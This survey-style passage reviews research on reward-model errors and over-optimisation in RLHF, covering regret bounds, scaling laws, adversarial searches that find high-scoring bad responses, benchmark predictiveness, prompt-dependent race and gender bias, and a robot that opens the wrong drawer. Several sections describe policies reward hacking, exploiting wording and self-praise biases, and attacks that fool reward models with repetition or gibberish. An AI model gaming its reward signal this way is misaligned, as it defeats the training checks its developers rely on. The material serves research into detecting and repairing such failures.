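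One study examined the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The best text found by a guided token search on the larger model scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. But the starting policy was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A KL penalty protects well against nonsense of this kind, but much less well against errors the policy already makes fairly often, such as confident false details.

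### Small average error and large regret

Reward models are usually judged by an average over a test set. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how much loss is compatible with a small average error. Let r(y) be a response's reward score and q(y) its true quality, on a common scale with fixed limits. The average squared error over the starting policy's responses is

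ε² = E[(r(y) − q(y))²]

Regret is the average true quality of a good comparison policy minus the average true quality of the responses that best-of-n returns. The bound on the damage from reward errors follows in three steps:

1. A response can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so best-of-n makes it at most n times as likely as before.
2. The average squared error among selected responses is therefore at most n·ε².
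3. The average size of their errors is at most the square root of this, √(n·ε²).

The full bound on regret has a second term for the chance that none of the draws is good enough. This term shrinks as n grows, while the error term grows. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases regret is about as large as √(n·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Suppose all the reward model's error is in one response in n, which it overrates by √n·ε. The average squared error is still ε², but for large n, n draws include that response 63% of the time. Best-of-n then selects it if it has the highest score.

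Suppose that 999 responses in 1,000 have a quality of 0.9 and a correct score of 0.9, while the remaining one has a quality of 0 and a score of 1. The average squared error is only 0.001. A single random response has an average quality of 0.90, but the response selected by best-of-1,000 has an average quality of 0.33.

The theorem shows that a low average error on the starting policy's responses cannot rule out such a failure, though it doesn't imply that every accurate reward model fails like this. The guarantee improves if good responses are already common and the developer chooses n well. Even then, worst-case regret falls only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing ε by a factor of eight reduces that regret by a factor of four.

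Huang and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes a response's probability increase linearly with its score instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, with an error of probability 0.0001, an advantage of 5 and β = 0.5, this penalty would limit the error's share to about 0.11%, compared with 69%. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while their method avoided the fall. However, the penalty also gives a smaller boost to a rare response that deserves a very high score.

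### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimisation first improves responses and then makes them worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

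Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted the results were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. As an illustration, if a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a KL of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400, then falls back to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were accurate up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

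Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the variance of quality. Selecting for higher scores then improves true quality, on average, by 75% of the increase in score, and this gain never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

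Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for the gold score to rise and then fall, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

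The gold model made these experiments affordable, but it used the same GPT-3 architecture as the models it evaluated, so they may all have shared errors that people would have noticed. The experiments also can't detect cases where the gold model's scores didn't match what people want.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and finds that the reinforcement learning curve fits well, but a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The curve's rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

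Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the initial rise and add the effect of training data. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Since the KL of best-of-n is close to log n for large n, the gain grows with the square root of KL. A reward model can't support unlimited gains, however, because it has learned from a limited number of comparisons. If σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL limit, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

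σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, allowing more KL doesn't raise this limit, and extra data raises it slowly. If p is 0.01, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the logarithmic term from 2.6 to 8.7. The formula explains why gains level off but not why they reverse, because the proof uses an ideal reward model whose score equals the expected quality given the data. Optimising that model harder never lowers expected quality.

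Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gain under best-of-n closely followed √(log M). For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992 for √(log M)). Exponential reweighting gave similar results. Both methods used a fixed pool of 8,192 stored responses per prompt, so the experiment could miss errors too rare to appear in that pool. Reinforcement learning might still reach those errors by changing the policy step by step.

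### Searching as a policy would

A tester can look for these errors by optimising against the reward model before a developer does. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), Pathmanathan and Huang present REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide the writing of new responses. To find bad responses with high scores, it works as follows:

1. Train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses.
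2. At each position in a response, take the policy's most likely next tokens.
3. Choose among them by the reward for the text so far and by how natural each token is.
4. Keep the finished response if it scores higher than the good response in the original pair.

REFORM looks for good responses with low scores by steering a normally trained policy towards low rewards. The steering relies on scoring unfinished text, which is an approximation because the reward model was trained on complete responses. REFORM searches around the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, adds the errors it finds to the training data with corrected preferences, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

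The new models were generally more robust to added verbosity, repetition and misspellings, but slightly less robust to capitalised words in some tests. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by a point or two. Policies trained with them were about as good as policies trained with the old models, or slightly better.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to attack a reward model. The policy earns a high reward when the target model scores its response above a threshold but a second reward model scores it very low. The second model stands in for human judgement, which would be too slow to collect during training.

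The researchers compared this with two other attacks. One replaced words with synonyms and kept the most successful of dozens of edited versions. The other trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as gave the best results. The table shows how often people preferred the response that the target model had scored lower:

| Target reward model | Synonym edits | Longer ordinary training | Policy trained to attack |
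|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The first model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Each figure comes from only about 50 pairs, but the gap between small edits and a full search is far too large to be due to the small sample.

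The ordinary policies did much less damage than the attacking ones, so a successful attack doesn't prove that normal training would find the same error. Still, after the researchers added about 1,000 of the attacks to the preference data, policies in normal training kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Adding many more made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

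### Letting the model into the test

Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process so that their contrast sets would test the task rather than one model's quirks. These searches use the model being tested to find its quirks, which makes sense for a reward model because a policy will exploit them.

However, these results are weak evidence about other models. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one reward model transferred weakly to another or not at all. Responses found by attacking one model would therefore be an unfair test for comparing it with others. An attack's success rate also doesn't estimate how often the model is wrong on ordinary responses, because the search selects for failures.

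Labels are also harder to trust. An editor who changes a film review knows which verdict the change should produce, but a search can produce a response that nobody planned. In one of REFORM's examples, a refusal to help with a cyberattack was full of misspellings and stray capitals. It scored −1.2, while a response that gave harmful advice scored 2.1. The refusal is clearly better for safety, but it deserves a low score as writing. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, with no human check, to test whether such responses still belonged to the intended category.

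Language-model judges can miss errors of this kind. In the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, people confirmed 83% of the failures, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The search by Bukharin and colleagues can miss them too, because it looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, and so does not favor a false detail that both overrate. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacks, so only strong disagreement is a useful warning sign.

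After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded, but the process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. The reward model could also still have errors that this attack doesn't find. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise say their method can't find every failure and doesn't guarantee robustness. Repairs can also cause new problems. *ARES* (2026), which searches for failures of the reward model alone and of the whole system, also tests whether the repaired system has begun to refuse harmless requests.

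## Whether edited tests predict what optimisation produces

Scoring a set of edited responses takes much less computing than training a policy to attack a reward model, so it would be useful to know how well the scores predict what a policy learns in ordinary training. Few studies have measured this directly. Most of the evidence concerns general reward-model benchmarks, whose responses are mostly written separately rather than edited from one another. A benchmark's success or failure at predicting training outcomes therefore doesn't show whether edited tests would predict them well.

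### RewardBench 2 scores and later performance

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* with their usefulness in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. To test best-of-n selection, they had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

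This is a fairly easy case for a benchmark to predict. The candidates came from a fixed policy, and best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence from that policy of at most 1.8 nats. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

For the second comparison, the researchers trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a similar model trained directly on preference pairs averaged 60.3. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well, close to 60.3.

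Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, gave poor results when used to train a Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu descend from the same base model, so a fairly small difference between them was enough to cause the problem. Performance also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different distribution of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

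The PPO result reported for each reward model comes from the best checkpoint over several training settings. A careful developer would deploy that checkpoint, but reporting only the best one hides any decline from training too long, so these results can't show whether a benchmark predicts over-optimisation.

### Errors that do little harm

One reason accuracy can be a poor guide is that some errors barely affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy that has a separate adjustable number, a logit, for each response to a prompt. A higher logit makes the response more probable relative to the others. Training changes each logit at the rate

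probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

In one of their examples, the policy initially gives the best response a probability of 0.05 and a mediocre one 0.50. Three bad responses share the rest. The table shows the initial rates with correct rewards, and with an error that scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones:

| Response | Probability | Correct reward | Rate | Reward with error | Rate with error |
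|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1.0 | +0.05 | 1.0 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 | −1.0 | −0.015 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's, and the best response becomes less probable at first. The policy can then spend a long time near the mediocre response, whereas with the error it moves straight towards the best one. The error would count as a failure in a directional test that compared the mediocre response with a bad one, even though it speeds up learning.

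Shang and colleagues call such an error beneficial. An error is benign if the policy is very unlikely to write the response, or if the wrong score is still below the policy's average reward, because the response then generally doesn't gain probability. An error is harmful if a bad response scores higher than the best one. A bad response with a middling score can also be harmful if the policy already writes it more often than the best response, because training can then move the policy towards it.

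The claim about unlikely responses holds only for a limited amount of training. The proof guarantees that an error is harmless when the response's probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. With one reasonable choice of constants, the threshold is about 5 in 10 million after one unit of time and 2 in 100 billion after two. This fits with exponential reweighting, which describes the policy after long enough training.

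To test these ideas on real language models, the researchers trained four policies against 13 reward models each. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold labels and measured the gain from training. They also defined a harm-aware accuracy, which forgives a wrong ranking if every worse response scores below the policy's average. Their published figures give these rank correlations with the gain:

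| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was the worst predictor for every policy, even though the researchers had relabelled its preferences with ArmoRM. Accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor, but still a weak one. The ranking behind the −0.9 depends on small differences, since all 13 gains for that policy lay between 0.21 and 0.28.

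The same reward model can also improve one policy and make another much worse. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest gain for the OLMo policy, 0.28. For the smaller Llama policy it produced a loss of 1.9, and a GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones in only 0.9% of comparisons. Its accuracy on the training prompts, 83%, ranked sixth and would not have predicted this loss. Its accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, 47%, was second lowest and would have been a useful warning, but the only model with a lower score, RM-Gemma-2B, gave the larger Llama policy its second-largest gain.

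A test may predict the results of training better if it checks why a judge chose a response. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. On HelpSteer3, the correlation between the models' accuracy and the performance of policies trained with them was 0.37. When the score also assessed the reasoning, the correlation was 0.95. The accuracies ranged only from 73% to 76%, though, and a range that narrow makes any correlation hard to detect.

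### A forecast from deletion edits

Edited tests have had one fairly direct trial. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer who changes a reward model can predict how the policy will respond. The paper defines a feature's price as the average drop in score when an editor deletes that feature, such as all headers, and keeps every other character. If the new reward model raises the price of headers, the policy should write more of them.

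They compared two forecasts. The first starts from the change in how much the reward model rewards each feature, measured with edits. It allows for features that tend to occur together, so if the policy usually writes headers and lists together, a larger reward for headers also predicts more lists. The second uses no edits. It scores the policy's current responses with the old and new reward models and computes the covariance between each feature and the change in score among responses to the same prompt.

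Suppose a new reward model raises the score of any response with headers by 0.5, and also adds 0.2 for every 100 words:

| Response | Headers | Length in hundreds of words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | No | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Yes | 4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Yes | 5 | 1.5 |

Deleting the headers reveals their effect, which is 0.5. Because the longer responses are also the ones with headers, the first forecast predicts some growth in length, in proportion to 0.25. It leaves out the reward for length itself, since an editor can't delete length as a separate feature. The second forecast predicts twice as much growth because the covariance of length with the change in score is 0.50.

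The experiment started from six partly trained policies with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately changed how much eight reward models reward headers and bold text, lists, closing summaries, and lists of resources. They trained a ninth as a placebo with the old preferences. Training each policy against each reward model took 54 runs of 200 steps, and the researchers fixed every forecast before the first run. In the runs against two of the eight altered models, many responses grew to the length limit, so the main analysis covers the other six.

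Both forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes whose predicted direction was the same for every starting policy. The covariance forecast explained 82% of the size of the changes, and the forecast from edits explained 50%. Most of the gap came from length. The forecast from edits explained 73% once it included the value of ordinary content, which the researchers measured by deleting sentences.

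This is good evidence that edits can show what a policy will do more of, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had used deletion pairs to change how much features were rewarded, and the forecast relied on the same kind of edit. They also knew which features to check, and even for the forecast from edits, they used the policy's own responses to learn which features occur together.

Deleting one feature at a time can also give a misleading estimate of how much each feature adds to the score. For the original reward model, deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. Either kind of formatting on its own preserved most of their combined effect on the score.

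Predicting which reward model would train the better policy was harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the score a policy was trained to raise and a gold score from two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance forecast ranked the changed reward models by their effect on this gap almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking of the planted changes had reversed. For three real upgrades of the reward model, the order did not change.

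### Prompts that differ only in race or gender

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* applies minimal edits to prompts and follows the effects through training. Its 2,582 pairs differ only in whether the prompt mentions a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. The labels describe how the two responses should relate to each other:

| Label | Pairs | What the two responses should do | Example |
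|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ, because the correct content differs | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A language model wrote the pairs, and another checked and labelled them under a policy developed with experts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels reflect contestable judgements about when race or gender should matter.

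They first fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person. This model treated the groups much alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it on the invariant pairs for 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, using a Skywork reward model. Its reward on new prompts rose, but its responses to the two groups also became more different. Language-model judges gave it lower scores than before for consistent advice, consistent tone, equal assumptions about ability, and not commenting on race or gender unasked.

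A test of the reward model helps explain this. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and scored each response under both versions of the prompt. They kept only responses without race or gender words that would need changing, so the text was identical both times. Any difference in score therefore came from the prompt. The table shows how much higher responses scored under the white or male prompt:

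| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Average of the two rows | +0.242 | +0.234 |
| First row minus second row | 0.178 | 0.291 |

The average shows that identical text scores higher when the user mentions a white person or a man. This training compares responses only within a prompt, so a constant advantage for one prompt cancels out and doesn't affect the policy. The difference in the last row does affect it. The margin between a response written for the male prompt and one written for the female prompt is 0.291 higher when the reward model scores both under the male prompt than under the female prompt. Training therefore rewards the policy for answering men and women differently, which a tester who reported only the average would miss.

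The researchers tried four ways to reduce the differences. One, Response Matching, adds a penalty when the policy's next-token probabilities differ between the two prompts. It did well on forced-choice tests, which ask for a yes-or-no decision or a letter, but much worse on open-ended answers. For example, when a white person asked how to reach a savings goal, the policy trained this way gave general advice about budgets and investments. For a Black person, it added Black-led institutions and churches, and an uncited claim that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster than those who don't.

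The average difference in next-token probabilities for that pair was 0.005, on a measure that cannot exceed 1. A small difference at each token can still produce very different responses. Suppose the two prompts lead to different tokens 0.5% of the time. A forced choice of one token will almost always match, but two 500-token responses will diverge somewhere in 92% of cases (1 − 0.995^500), and the rest of each response then builds on different text.

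After ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy scored better than before on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, both in accuracy and in bias on ambiguous questions, even though all four of its open-ended scores had fallen. DiscrimEval, another forced-choice test, did show a wider gap between groups, so forced-choice tests don't always miss the change. But a good result in a format suited to classifiers was not enough to predict how the policy would write.

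The method that worked best on open-ended answers takes the policy's own responses to both prompts, swaps the race or gender words where necessary, and scores them all under the same prompt. Training then reduces the difference in average reward. The method therefore applies minimal edits to whatever the policy is writing at that stage of training. Even so, it only slowed the growth of the differences, and none of the four methods restored the consistency the model had before reinforcement learning.

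The open-ended scores are also limited because each judge saw only one response and had to imagine how it would change for the other group. The three judges gave identical scores about 81% of the time on invariant pairs, but most scores were near the maximum, and agreement beyond chance was only fair.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A robotics example shows that two common checks can both give good results while a specific error spreads. In *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to open the middle one of several drawers. A reward model called Robometer scores each attempt from camera images. Some attempts open the upper drawer instead, and Robometer scores them almost as highly as successes.

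Its overall accuracy hides this. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. For attempts by the untrained policy it was 0.850, which looks good. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing. But wrong-drawer failures were just 17% of all failures, and the others were easy to recognise:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

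Even if every wrong-drawer attempt had scored higher than every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

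The reward model scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes, but training still made both more common because both scored well above average. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. Luo and colleagues check for this problem by running the untrained policy, labelling its attempts, and flagging the reward model if the unwanted behaviour scores higher than the attempts it competes with. The check's result matched what happened in training in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. They predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements of a block-stacking task. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

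They also repaired the reward with an edit. After each attempt, the simulator moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, and Robometer scores the new images. This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. Training on the repaired reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

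These edits work unusually well because the simulator has an exact record of which objects to move and whether the robot succeeded. A language-model rewriter has no such record of what a response contains. The check also requires someone to have decided that the wrong drawer was a category worth counting. Still, it shows that a sample of the policy's own attempts can predict a failure that overall accuracy does not reveal.

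### Biases that a policy never learns

A test can also make the opposite error and find a bias that never affects training. An editor can add a feature to any response, but a policy learns to use a feature only if some of its responses already have it.

The covariance forecast shows how much this matters. For a feature that is present in a share p of responses and unrelated to other features, the predicted early change is proportional to

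price × p × (1 − p)

In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 39% of the starting policies' responses had a closing summary and 3% had a list of resources. If both features earned the same extra reward, the formula predicts that summaries would initially grow eight times as much as resource lists. The two biases would look equally serious in an edited test.

An even rarer feature may never occur in training. Each of those runs sampled 102,400 responses, so a feature found in one response in a million had a 90% chance of never appearing. But rarity alone doesn't make a feature safe, because a large enough reward can offset it.

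*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted several biases in a language-model judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it. On both datasets, the policy learned to exploit a bias towards particular wording and another towards self-praise. It did not exploit the planted bias in two other settings. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare there and that the policy might have found it with much more training.

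If a developer retrains a reward model to remove every bias that an editor can demonstrate, some of that work may have no effect on the policy, and the retraining could make the reward model less accurate elsewhere. But a bias that has no effect on one policy may matter for another that more often writes the kind of text that triggers it.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies makes a like-for-like comparison between edited tests and tests on a policy's own responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they measured quality with reward models instead of people and looked mainly at features they had planted.

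A fair study would use the same number of human labels for each test, one on edited pairs and the other on pairs of responses that the policy wrote itself. The policy's responses could come from the starting policy, best-of-n selection or a short training run. They couldn't come from the end of the full training run, because those are the responses the tests are supposed to predict.

The researchers would then have to commit to their predictions before training and measure the results at several points during it, since the best reward model after 30 steps may not be the best after 200. They would also need placebo reward models to show how much policies differ when nothing important has changed. Finally, they would need to test several policies, some related to the reward models and some not.

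People who don't know which reward model was used would compare the final responses and describe any new habits they notice. A list of habits drawn up in advance would favour the edited test, because the people who wrote the list would probably have thought of the same features when they wrote the edits. The study should count both the habits that no edit covered and the biases that the edits revealed but no policy learned.

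It would also have to be large. With 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 reward models. With one policy and three training runs for each reward model, that is 141 runs, each of which takes hundreds of GPU-hours according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues.
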